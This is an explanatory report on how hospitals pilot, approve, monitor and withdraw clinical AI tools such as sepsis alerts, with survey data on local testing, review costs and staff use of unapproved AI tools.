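A pilot needs a comparison group because care changes for other reasons, such as a bad flu season or a new sepsis campaign. Two trials described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* show what a comparison can reveal:

| Trial | Patients with sepsis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One emergency department, patients assigned at random | 285 with the alert, 313 without | Median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours |
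| Thai hospital, groups assigned at random | 256 with the alert, 318 without | Share given antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4% |

In the first trial, the alert came with an automatic message to a pharmacist, so a hospital that copied only the alert might not get the same result. Both results cover only patients who had sepsis. They don't show how many other patients got antibiotics they didn't need, which a pilot also has to count.

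The imaginary hospital could switch the alert on in half its wards for three months. Assigning whole wards is better than assigning individual patients, because a nurse who gets alerts for some patients may watch the rest differently. The three-month test couldn't use the Thai trial's outcome as its main one, because detecting a rise from 60% to 68% would take about 560 sepsis cases in each group, or almost three years at 33 cases a month.

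The hospital can measure the response to alerts much sooner. If the model flags 100 patients a month across the hospital, half the wards will have about 150 flagged patients in three months. That is enough to estimate how often a nurse assesses a flagged patient within 30 minutes, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The evidence that faster treatment helps has to come from larger trials, but the pilot shows whether local staff respond quickly enough for patients to benefit.

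The plan should also list the harms to measure, such as antibiotics given to patients who turn out to have no infection, transfers to intensive care that proved unnecessary, and sepsis cases where staff waited for an alert that never came. Someone outside the project should be able to stop the pilot if any of these becomes more common.

A pilot can also show that clinicians don't use a tool much. In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model that predicts death after surgery kept most of its accuracy on live patients, but clinicians used it in only a subset of cases during the pilot. A hospital that finds low use has to learn why before it pays for a full rollout.

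### How a pilot becomes permanent

A pilot can become routine use because nobody schedules a decision on whether to keep the tool. The project team moves on, staff get used to the tool, and switching it off starts to look like a loss. By then the comparison wards may have started using it too, leaving the hospital unable to measure the difference it makes.

A formal rollout can also go ahead without evidence of benefit. After a one-month pilot of the Brussels chat assistant, the hospital made it available everywhere, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure clinical outcomes or time saved because they considered a controlled study unsuitable for a first deployment. The pilot showed that doctors would use the assistant, but did not show whether it helped them or their patients. Users also gave less feedback after the rollout, so the pilot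 is the best time to collect it.

When an approval has an end date, IT staff switch the tool off or return it to silent mode on that date unless the committee has made a new decision. The committee should meet a few weeks earlier, so that an alert nurses rely on doesn't suddenly disappear. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) proposes similar "sunset" clauses for tools that keep learning from new data, if there is no way to monitor them. These tools would be approved for a short period and then have to pass validation again.

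### The decision

After the pilot, the committee has four main options:

- **Approve** the use as requested.
- **Approve with conditions**, such as extra checks or a change to the workflow.
- **Restrict** the tool to the patients, wards or tasks where it worked.
- **Refuse**, and record what evidence would justify a new request.

Ngwu recommends that the approval also list prohibited uses and the data the tool depends on. For the sepsis alert, a conditional approval could read:

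> The committee approves version 2.1 of the sepsis model, at a cut-off of 20, to prompt a nurse to assess adult patients on the medical and surgical wards. The approval runs from March 1 to August 31, 2027, and excludes children, maternity patients and intensive care. Staff must not use a low score to rule out sepsis, and the model must not order tests or drugs. Each ward names a nurse on every shift to answer alerts, and routine checks for sepsis continue. The model needs live vital signs and blood counts. If either feed fails, IT tells the wards within an hour. The clinical lead, data scientist and IT manager named in the register review the agreed measures, and any of them can pause the alert. The committee must agree to any new version, cut-off or data feed before it reaches the wards. The alert returns to silent mode on September 1 unless the committee renews this approval.

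The first condition matters because the model misses many cases. Without that condition, a low score could reassure a nurse who suspects sepsis.

### Monitoring after approval

A hospital can't assume that the vendor will monitor its tool. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

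Stanford Health Care's method, which Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025) describe in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, covers whether the system is running, whether it is still accurate and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each plan specifies the measures, when to review them, who must act and what they must do. IHI reports that some organizations share responsibility for each model among a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The sepsis alert could have this plan:

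| Measure | How often | Who looks | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | Daily, by automatic count | IT manager | None for two days: check the feed at once |
| Workload | Weekly | Clinical lead | More than 35 patients flagged in a week: look for the cause |
| Sepsis cases caught | Monthly | Data scientist | 14 or fewer of 33: review the missed cases |
| Sepsis cases caught | Quarterly | All three | 50 or fewer of 100: pause the alert |
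| Response times and unneeded antibiotics | Quarterly | Clinical lead | Worse than in the pilot: change the workflow or restrict use |
| Serious harm linked to the alert | At once | Clinical lead | One case: review the same day, and pause if it could happen again |

### How the trigger works

The quarterly trigger is based on the assumption that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases when the committee approved it. If it still does, it should catch about 60 of the next 100, though the number will vary by chance. There is about a 3% probability that it would catch 50 or fewer and be paused needlessly. With four checks a year, that would happen in about one year in ten. If the model's true sensitivity has dropped to 45%, the trigger has an 87% chance of detecting the drop in the first quarter. If sensitivity has dropped only to 50%, the trigger would miss the drop almost half the time.

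 A drop to 50% is harder to find, and the trigger would miss it almost half the time.

The monthly check is quicker but less reliable. With only 33 cases, an unchanged model has about a 3% chance of catching 14 or fewer in any month, so the chance of at least one false trigger a year is roughly 30%. It is therefore reasonable to respond to a trigger by reviewing the missed cases, but not by pausing the model. Dolin and colleagues argue for treating monitoring as formal statistical testing, which requires a hospital to work out these error rates before it sets a limit.

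Both checks are slow because clinicians first have to establish who had sepsis. The daily count of flagged patients doesn't require that review. At 100 flagged patients a month, two days with no flags would happen by chance only about once in 800 two-day periods, so a broken feed is a more likely explanation.

A trigger shows that something has changed, but not what. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites work by Kim and colleagues showing that a successful model can seem to get worse. If a nurse responds to an alert and early treatment prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining the model on those records could make it stop flagging similar patients. The team should therefore read a sample of cases before changing the model.

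Pausing the alert is also risky if nurses have stopped looking for sepsis themselves. Ward staff need to know immediately that the alert is off, and the routine checks set out in the approval have to be good enough to replace it.

### New versions, patients and data feeds

A new version of a tool can be a different model under the same name. Epic's first sepsis model used one fixed formula, while the second is a different type of model that each hospital trains on its own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. A hospital switching from the first to the second should run the new version silently while the old one stays in use, then choose a new cut-off. For a small update, rerunning a saved set of test cases and comparing the results may be enough.

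Changes to the data feed are easier to miss because the tool stays the same. The Toronto model failed because of an image format, and a new laboratory method or ultrasound machine could cause a similar failure. Before changing a feed, IT and laboratory staff should check the register for tools that depend on it.

Hospitals can track changes in patient mix with a population stability index. For each group of patients, an analyst multiplies the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives an index above 0.25 as an example of a trigger. Suppose the share of patients under 50 falls from 30% to 15%, the share aged 50 to 69 falls from 40% to 35%, and the share aged 70 or over rises from 30% to 50%:

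(−0.15 × ln 0.50) + (−0.05 × ln 0.875) + (0.20 × ln 1.67) = 0.21

This large shift would not set off the trigger. But in the Boston-area test of Epic's second model, older patients had far more false alarms. Nurses would notice the extra alerts long before the index reached 0.25, so the hospital should also track the number of alerts.

### Withdrawing a tool

Liao and colleagues distinguish retiring a tool that worked but is no longer needed from removing one because of errors or poor performance. A hospital can schedule a retirement for a convenient date, but it may have to remove a faulty tool the same day it discovers the problem, and it then has to find out which patients the errors affected.

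The hospital should write the withdrawal plan before launch. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* recommends using the plan when a tool fails, harms patients, consistently underperforms or loses technical support, for example because the vendor goes out of business. For the sepsis alert, the plan would name who tells the wards, which checks replace the alert, and every screen, handover list and order template that uses the score. IT staff have to clear the score from all of them. If they only stop new scores from arriving, a screen may keep showing a patient's last score, and a nurse could mistake yesterday's low score for a current one.

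## How many hospitals carry out the checks, and what the checks cost

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report testing at least some of it on local data, but far fewer report testing nearly all of it. The national surveys described here don't show how many hospitals test AI scribes or chat tools.

The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey on information technology. One person answers for each hospital, usually the chief information officer. In the survey, "predictive AI" means models that classify patients or estimate a risk, such as the risk of sepsis or a missed appointment.

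### Testing of predictive AI

In September 2025 the federal health IT office, ONC, published hospital survey results for 2023 and 2024. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals (51%) responded, and ONC weighted their answers to represent all nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US. An estimated 71% used predictive AI inside the electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023. The table shows how many of those hospitals had tested their models on local data.

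| Check | Any model, 2023 | All or most models, 2023 | Any model, 2024 | All or most models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Press reports often give lower figures of 61% for accuracy testing and 44% for bias testing. These come from a *Health Affairs* study by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues, summarized in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025). Nong's team used the 2023 survey and probably applied ONC's "all or most" threshold, since their results are very close to ONC's figures for that threshold in that year. Comparing their 61% with the 82% for 2024 would therefore exaggerate the increase in testing. Measured the same way in both years,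 the share of hospitals that had tested any model for accuracy rose by two percentage points, and the share that had tested all or most rose by eight.

Only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, and about 5% said they had tested none for bias. Most of the other hospitals that didn't report testing answered "don't know", so the true share that had tested at least one model for accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 97%. But the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's IT. If that person doesn't know whether the models were tested, the hospital probably has no register that records it.

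### What the survey answers can't show

Hospitals reported the share of models evaluated with "data from your hospital or health system". A rural hospital could therefore answer "all" if analysts at its parent system's main campus had tested the models on patients there. The share also counted every model equally, so a hospital that tested nine minor models but not its sepsis alert could truthfully answer "most". The survey gave sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy but set no minimum number of cases. It had no questions about whether the test came before launch or what the hospital did with a bad result.

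In the fall of 2024, Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, said "I don't know of a single health system in the U.S." that could do the validation AI needs, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). The survey results may be much more positive because a hospital could answer yes after one small test, while Califf's high standard included continued testing where the AI is used.

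Advisory Board's *More hospitals are adopting AI. But do they have a governance strategy?* reports that only 22% of the 182 hospital leaders surveyed by the research firm Black Book in October and November 2025 said they could produce a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. This is a consultancy survey, and a complete audit trail covers more than test results, but the finding suggests that many hospitals would struggle to prove that they do the checks they report.

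Half the hospitals did not answer the national survey. Weighting corrects for differences in size, ownership and region, but not for the possibility that hospitals with well-run AI programs were more likely to respond.

### Generative AI has spread faster

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the 2024 survey to study tools that produce text, such as scribes. Of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% used generative AI inside the record and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The paper then compared hospitals' use and plans with how thoroughly they checked their predictive models. A hospital got credit for each of three checks it ran on most or all of those models: a test for accuracy, a test for bias and a check after launch.

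| Checks on predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| One | 61.1% | 17.6% |
| Two | 55.0% | 21.1% |
| All three | 40.2% | 40.2% |

The paper's summary states that hospitals with robust local evaluation were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than already using it. The raw figures show an even split between those two groups. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison that adjusts for size, ownership, record vendor and other differences. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to soon, those with all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to have started using it than those with only one check.

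Everson and colleagues plausibly suggest that the careful hospitals were waiting for better evidence, but large hospital chains could also produce the pattern. For-profit hospitals reported the most testing of any ownership group in ONC's figures, with 83% checking all or most models for accuracy. Only 6.5% of for-profit hospitals used generative AI in 2024, while 51.4% planned to. The analysis adjusted for ownership, but one decision at a chain's headquarters can determine the answers for dozens of hospitals. The group with one check was also small, about 10% of the hospitals with predictive models.

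Many of those plans went ahead. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed 2,203 hospitals from the 2025 survey, which had a 55% response rate. It found that 77% used generative AI, 69% used predictive AI and 81% used at least one of them. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. AI generated discharge summaries at 34% of hospitals, and 32% had a chatbot for patients.

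The 77% includes tools outside the health record, which the 2024 figure left out. Inside the record, use of generative AI still nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% to 61%. The figures for predictive AI, 71% of hospitals in 2024 and 57% inside the record in 2025, are not comparable, because the questions changed in the same way and ONC left "don't know" answers out of the 71%. Hospitals are unlikely to have switched off enough models to explain the difference.

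Richwine and colleagues give no figures on testing, so the national data on local evaluation end in 2024. Those data cover only predictive models, not AI scribes, which are now the most widely used AI tool in US hospitals.

### Features that come with the record system

According to ONC, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the supplier of their health record system in 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 24% used only these models in 2023.

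These features can bypass the purchasing and IT checks described earlier because the hospital already has the contract, the business associate agreement and the connection to the record. The staff member who manages the record system may only have to change a setting, and nobody has a reason to tell the committee unless hospital policy requires it.

It is unknown how often AI features in health record systems are switched on without review. The surveys count where models come from but not how they were switched on. In Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), health IT leaders describe the same gap in business software, where no committee reviews AI that switches on inside an existing system. AI features in record systems could differ, because clinicians see them and may ask questions.

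Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, questioned a scheduling tool in their record system. The tool predicted which patients would miss an appointment, partly from their ethnicity, financial class and body mass index, and double-booked their slots. It might have passed a check of accuracy alone, but patients who already had trouble getting to a clinic risked a shorter visit. The health system instead offered likely no-shows flexible times, video visits, and help with transport or childcare, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

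Hospitals do test some vendor features. In 2024, 80% of hospitals using Epic, the market-leading record system, had tested all or most of their predictive models for accuracy, compared with 52% of hospitals using other systems. But Nong's team found that local testing was more common where hospitals built their own models, probably because building and testing a model take similar skills. Epic's customers may have more of those skills, or belong to hospital systems that do.

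Even a committee that hears about every feature could have too many to review. Providence, a large US health system, launched twelve Epic AI tools in April 2026, according to iccn's newsletter *the deployment has already happened*, which cites Becker's. Providence may have reviewed all twelve, but at the pace Stanford planned for in 2024, one assessment a month, that would take a year.

### What a review costs in time and money

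Stanford Health Care has published more than most about the work involved. Its review, called a FURM assessment (for fair, useful and reliable models), has three stages, which cover whether the tool is worth having, how to install it, and how to measure its effects. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team had enough staff to complete one stage of one assessment a month, with two in progress at any time, which implies that each stage takes about two months. Twelve stages a year is enough to take four tools through all three, which fits Stanford's goal of three to five launches a year.

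Each assessment draws on clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts, ethicists and administrators. Few hospitals have that range of staff. The ethics part involves interviews with eight to ten people, including patients, and Stanford designed it to take no more than 30 days (Stanford HEAL-AI's *Our Process*). Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that the financial projections depend on access to the finance department, which other institutions may find harder to get.

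The reviews can also save money. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to integrate one model into a workflow, so turning down one unsuitable tool could pay for a good deal of reviewing. Stanford advanced two of the first six tools. It did not advance a model for spotting a type of heart attack in the emergency department, because the model would have affected only about 150 patients a year. Another, meant to prevent emergency visits by cancer patients, would have needed full-time nurses to call a fairly small group.

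The Digital Medicine Society's *AI procurement strategy* gives a fuller budget, putting the first-year cost of an imaginary sepsis tool at over $800,000. The listed items total $800,000, but that includes $25,000 for shutting the tool down years later, so the first-year cost is $775,000. Of this, $180,000 is for specialist staff such as a data scientist, the item closest to testing and monitoring. The figures are invented, but they suggest that testing is a modest share of the cost of a large project. Testing could be nearly the whole cost of a feature that comes free with the record system, so hospitals may be tempted to skip the testing.

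Figures on budgets and request backlogs come mainly from companies with something to sell. In Black Book's survey, hospitals planned to spend a median of 4.2% of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance. Large systems planned to spend 6.8%, and small hospitals 2.3% of much smaller budgets. A November 2025 report from Elion, a health technology research company, drew on interviews at more than 20 leading health systems and a survey of their committees. Most committees received four to six AI requests a month, but half settled fewer than three.

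If a committee receives five requests a month and decides two, 36 are waiting after a year. The next request waits 18 months for a decision, even if the review takes only two months. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026), a survey of just over two dozen leaders run with the firm KLAS Research, reports significant gaps in validation and in places to test tools safely.

Some large systems aim to be much faster. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, targets 30 days from an idea to a decision, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). It assigns the reviews to teams in each area of work and adds AI to the duties of its existing board committees. The target doesn't show how long decisions actually take or how much testing they include.

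### Where hospitals have the least money

Hospitals differ widely, and belonging to a multi-hospital system matters more than size. The figures below are from ONC for 2024. A critical access hospital is a small, usually remote hospital with about 25 beds or fewer.

| Type of hospital | Used predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
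| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% |
| Part of a system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |

The gap in accuracy testing is 9 percentage points between large and small hospitals and 35 points between system members and independent hospitals. The gap between system and independent hospitals was 22 points a year earlier. It grew because testing increased at system hospitals and stayed at about the same level at independent ones.

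Independent hospitals also use less AI, which limits how many of their patients are exposed to untested models. Multiplying the columns shows that about 22% of independent hospitals and 21% of system hospitals used predictive AI without reporting accuracy tests for most of it. The risk of an untested model is therefore not confined to poor hospitals, but an independent hospital that adopts a tool is less likely than a system hospital to notice a problem with it.

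Scribes and other generative AI tools may change this balance. In the 2025 survey, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after adjusting for other differences, but Richwine and colleagues found no clear gap for generative AI. Generative tools need less structured data from the record, so a small hospital can start using one without the technical staff who could test it.

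### The argument over lighter review

Review can delay tools that would help patients. In the emergency department trial described earlier, a sepsis alert cut the median time to antibiotics by 0.7 hours. If such an alert waited 18 months for review, the hospital's patients would go without that benefit in the meantime. A small hospital may never be able to do the full set of tests, so a strict rule requiring them could permanently leave its patients without useful tools.

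A review committee can't know whether a tool will help before testing it. Nong told the University of Minnesota that hospitals with fewer resources buy products "off the shelf", which developers may have designed for very different patients. Waiving tests for these hospitals would remove the check where a tool is most likely to suit the patients poorly. Nong's team warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which well-funded hospitals get both the tools and the assurance that they work.

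Nong and colleagues also suggest that hospitals may skip local testing because of its cost, or because they lack the technical skill, get no financial reward, underestimate the harm, or believe nobody requires it. Cheaper tests would address only some of these reasons. The belief that nobody requires local testing is largely correct in the United States, since the federal rules described earlier don't specifically require a local accuracy test.

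Lighter review makes sense for tools that can do little harm. If three of the five monthly requests are for low-risk uses and a staff member can settle them in a day, the committee, which makes two decisions a month, can handle the rest without reducing the testing of high-risk tools. A hospital's lack of money is a weak reason on its own for lighter review. A sepsis alert can miss sepsis as often in a 25-bed hospital as in a 900-bed one, so a hospital that can't afford the test needs someone else to share it.

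### Fast tracks and shared help

Stanford first required an assessment for every proposed AI system, then added a step that decides which ones need it. Nigam Shah, Stanford's chief data scientist, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Stanford wields a 'FURM' test on AI* that a tool for transcribing internal Zoom meetings does not need an assessment. Such a tool still needs a security review, because it can record patients' details, as the one at the Ontario hospital did. Stanford also shortened the assessment when staff proposed using GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. The team reviewed only the ethical questions before a pilot, and skipped the estimates of usefulness and cost.

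Duke uses stages instead. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a platform on which staff can save a reusable task for a language model that searches and summarizes patient records:

| Stage | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| Personal use | A clinician reviews the output every time |
| About 6 to 20 users | At least 30 runs checked for accuracy, completeness, relevance and safety, plus teaching material |
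| All eligible staff | Formal approval, then continuing automated checks, with major findings reported to the governance body |

Two tasks had completed the last stage, and the rest were still limited to individuals or small groups. Duke logs every run with its response and sources, so it can find the users a fault affected.

Thirty runs without an error still can't rule out an error rate of 10%, by the rule of dividing 3 by the number checked. If ten people each ran the task five times a day, that rate would produce five faulty answers daily. This many errors may be acceptable while a few trained users check each answer, but thirty runs would be poor evidence for a launch across the whole health system, which is why the later checks matter.

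Most of the evidence for fast tracks shows that hospitals can run them. To find out whether fast tracks are safe, a hospital would have to put some tools through both the fast track and the full review, then count the faults that only the full review found. Hospitals don't seem to have published such a comparison.

Better, though indirect, evidence supports sharing the work. In a multi-hospital system, one team of analysts already serves many sites, and member hospitals report far more testing than independent hospitals do. Part of that gap must come from money, and part from the survey wording, which lets a hospital count tests done elsewhere in its system. Still, small hospitals report nearly as much testing as large ones, which would be hard to explain if each hospital had to do its own.

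Independent hospitals would need an outside body to play that role. Nong has pointed to the regional extension centers that ONC set up to help hospitals and clinics install electronic health records. Minnesota has begun something similar for AI, a statewide hub that collects research and practical resources for very different health organizations. *MN‐AIR (Minnesota AI and Informatics Resource) Hub* (Nong, Schulte and colleagues, 2025) describes the early work, which was to ask health system leaders what they used, how they governed it and what help they needed. Stanford gives away its interview guides, templates and sample reports, so another hospital doesn't have to design its own ethics review, though someone there still has to find the patients and conduct the interviews.

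## How common unapproved use is, and why staff turn to it

No survey gives a reliable figure for how many hospital staff use AI tools without approval. Headline results from three recent company surveys range from 17% to 72%, but the 17% is a share of people and the 72% is a share of organizations.

### Three company surveys

Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* gives the lowest figure. *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (TechTarget, 2026) reports a survey by Imprivata, and *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports one by Paubox. Wolters Kluwer, Imprivata and Paubox all sell related products, so each has an interest in showing that the problem is large.

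| Sponsor and what it sells | Date | Who answered | What they reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolters Kluwer: AI reference tools for clinicians | December 2025 | 518 US health staff: 256 clinicians ("providers") and 262 administrators | They had used an unapproved AI tool | 17%; another 40% had come across one but not used it |
| Imprivata: access control | Published September 2026 | 250 US healthcare leaders in charge of identity security or AI strategy | Their organization deploys AI without formal IT approval, at least occasionally | 72% |
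| Paubox: secure email | Published November 2026 | 151 healthcare leaders | They had found an AI-built tool handling patient data that IT and security staff didn't know about | 70% |

Wolters Kluwer (2026) adds in its press release that "one in 10" had used an unapproved tool for direct patient care, but does not say one in ten of whom. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* applies the figure to all respondents, which would be about 52 people. Only about 38 clinicians admitted any unapproved use, so at least 14 of the 52 would have to be administrators. That is possible, since some administrators have clinical backgrounds. If the figure instead means one in ten of those who had used an unapproved tool, it comes to nine people, less than 2% of the sample.

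The scope of Imprivata's 72% is also unclear. TechTarget applies it to AI agents, while *Most health systems deploy AI tools without formal IT approval* (Gliadkovskaya, 2026) applies it to "AI tools or agents". The broader reading is more likely, because only 28% of the organizations had deployed agents and 44% were testing them. These also add up to 72%, so the narrower reading would mean that every organization deploying or testing agents had bypassed IT at some point. A tool can also have IT approval without a review committee's approval, or the reverse.

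Nearly nine in ten of the Paubox respondents said that security or compliance staff usually or always review AI-written code that touches patient data before it goes live. Yet 70% had found an unknown tool, which is possible because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. The 70% doesn't represent hospitals in general. Paubox's *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026) appears to describe the same survey, which covered only organizations that already use AI coding assistants, 63% of them hospitals and health systems.

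### Why the figures can't be compared

Suppose each of a hospital's 500 staff independently has a 1% chance of using an unapproved tool. The chance that nobody uses one is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so across many such hospitals, over 99% would have at least one user. A survey asking staff whether they use unapproved tools would give a figure of about 1%, while a survey asking fully informed leaders whether anyone at their hospital does would give about 99%.

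Leaders don't hear about every user. If they learn of only one in five, about 63% of these hospitals would still report a case. Staff also copy each other, so use may cluster. If staff adopted tools in whole teams of ten, with a 1% chance for each team, only 39% of hospitals would have any users, although the expected number of users would be the same. A finding that, say, 70% of organizations report unapproved use therefore can't show whether it is rare or routine among their staff.

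Even surveys of individuals can differ because of their wording. Wolters Kluwer cites another survey in which 58% of frontline health staff had used free, generic AI tools for work in the previous month, compared with the 17% who admitted using an "unauthorized" one. Some of the 58% may work where such tools are allowed or where no rule covers them.

Other staff may not want to admit that they use unapproved AI. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people across industries and countries, in which 44% said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% said they had avoided revealing when they used it. The true share in health care could therefore be well above 17%.

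### Surveys of doctors and nurses

The most informative academic survey, though small, is *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). The survey went to all 70 hospitalists, the clinicians who look after inpatients, at a large US academic hospital in August 2025. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in clinical work, although the hospital had not endorsed any tool. That is 51% of the whole group, even if none of the other 16 used AI. But using a tool that the hospital hasn't endorsed may not break any rule, and most users turned to AI for a given task less than a quarter of the time.

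Twenty-eight of the 36 used OpenEvidence, a free service for US clinicians that draws its answers from medical journals. Four used ChatGPT, so a hospital that looked only for ChatGPT would have missed most of the 36.

*Assessment of Non-Institutional AI Tool Usage Among Clinicians* (Pungitore and Mosier, 2026) reports that 43 of 44 respondents to a May and June 2026 survey at an Arizona medical school and its partner hospital had used AI tools that their institution did not provide or manage. But about 2,000 people could have responded, and those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. The survey is therefore better evidence of what people use these tools for than of how many people use them. Uses ranged from writing emails to getting help with diagnosis.

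A larger survey covers nurses but has no separate figure for unapproved tools. In *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, Carter (2026) surveyed 1,136 US nurses from a commercial online panel in June and July 2026. In the previous 12 months, 65.3% had used generative AI for work, but some may have used tools their employer supplied. Self-reports can also be imprecise. In this survey, 40 nurses who reported no work use in the past year also said they used AI for clinical tasks at least weekly.

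### What network traffic and chat logs show

Traffic studies measure what people do, so they don't depend on admissions. Netskope, which sells security software, analyzed 13 months of activity at some of its healthcare customers worldwide, according to Tarre (2026), in *GenAI drives patient data policy breaches in healthcare*. TechTarget reports a large shift away from personal accounts:

| Type of generative AI account | A year earlier | Latest figure |
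|---|---|---|
| Personal | 82% | 32% |
| Managed by the organization | 12% | 56% |
| Both | 5% | 10% |

Each column adds up to nearly 100%, so these appear to be shares of the people who use generative AI, not of all staff. Healthcare Digital's *Netskope Threat Labs* reports that 43% of healthcare workers use personal accounts at work. This is probably also a share of AI users, since it is almost exactly the sum of the 32% and 10%. Across all industries, Netskope found that 47% of generative AI users used personal accounts (ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year*).

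The shift supports the view of Jessica Lamb, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. In Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings*, she says unapproved use is much less of a problem now that most organizations provide a chatbot and have explained the rules. However, although the share of users with personal accounts roughly halved, the number of people using them would still have risen if the total number of AI users more than doubled over the same year.

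Network monitoring can also miss a doctor who uses a personal phone on a mobile connection. Veeva's clinical trial record *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that many trainees at Cambridge Health Alliance, near Boston, already use OpenEvidence, although the health system has blacklisted it. Netskope's customers may also be unusual, since they have all bought security software.

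Staff can use a hospital-managed account for unapproved purposes. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* analyzed 30,503 conversations with an approved, privacy-compliant chat tool over 11 months. Non-clinicians started 98% of them, mostly for administrative work such as writing emails. However, 5.9% of the conversations, or about 1,800, involved clinical decisions, which the tool was not intended for. Some of these may have been about the staff members' own health. A traffic study would count them all as use of a hospital-managed tool.

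### The reasons staff give

Staff most often use unapproved tools to work faster. In Wolters Kluwer's companion article to its report *Shadow AI* (2026), 45% of those who had used an unapproved tool gave this as their main reason, and 24% cited better functionality than the approved tools offered. In the full report, one in three either had no approved tool or had one that lacked a function they wanted. Staff may therefore use an unapproved tool even when their hospital has approved one for the same task.

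Among those who had used an unapproved tool, 26% of clinicians and 10% of administrators did so out of curiosity. These percentages represent about ten clinicians and five administrators, too few to support Wolters Kluwer's suggestion that clinicians may be more willing to take risks.

Junior clinicians are about as likely as clinicians overall to use unapproved tools. In the same survey, 14% of those with less than five years' experience had used one, compared with 15% of all clinicians. Bagla and colleagues expected younger, less experienced hospitalists to use AI more, but found no clear difference by age or years of practice.

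Doctors' own words give a better sense of what they are missing. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed written answers from 357 Swedish doctors in the winter of 2023–24. The researchers had asked how AI affected the doctors' work and were surprised to read about unapproved tools, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts and devices. Some doctors discussed rare conditions or puzzling symptoms with it, as they would with a colleague. One used it to turn complex radiology reports into letters that patients could understand. The survey included only doctors who already used AI, so it can't show how common any of this was.

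Slow approval is another likely cause. Rader and Brownstein (2026), in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, compare chatbot users to clinicians who photographed wounds on their own phones and shared the pictures through messaging apps before hospitals had a secure way to do it. They argue that staff will work around even an open and well-meaning committee if it takes too long, since a doctor who faces an 18-month backlog can open a chatbot in seconds.

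Some staff don't know what the rules are. Wolters Kluwer asked how familiar people were with their organization's AI policies:

| Familiarity with AI policies | Clinicians | Administrators |
|---|---|---|
| Helps write or review them | 9% | 30% |
| Very familiar, follows them closely | 35% | 41% |
| Aware of the main policies | 29% | 17% |
| Somewhat aware, unsure of details | 21% | 9% |
| Not aware of any | 6% | 3% |

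The press release compares awareness of the policies using only the middle row, which makes clinicians look better informed than administrators. Adding the top three rows reverses the result, with 73% of clinicians and 88% of administrators knowing at least the main policies. The people who write the rules may therefore overestimate how well everyone else knows them.

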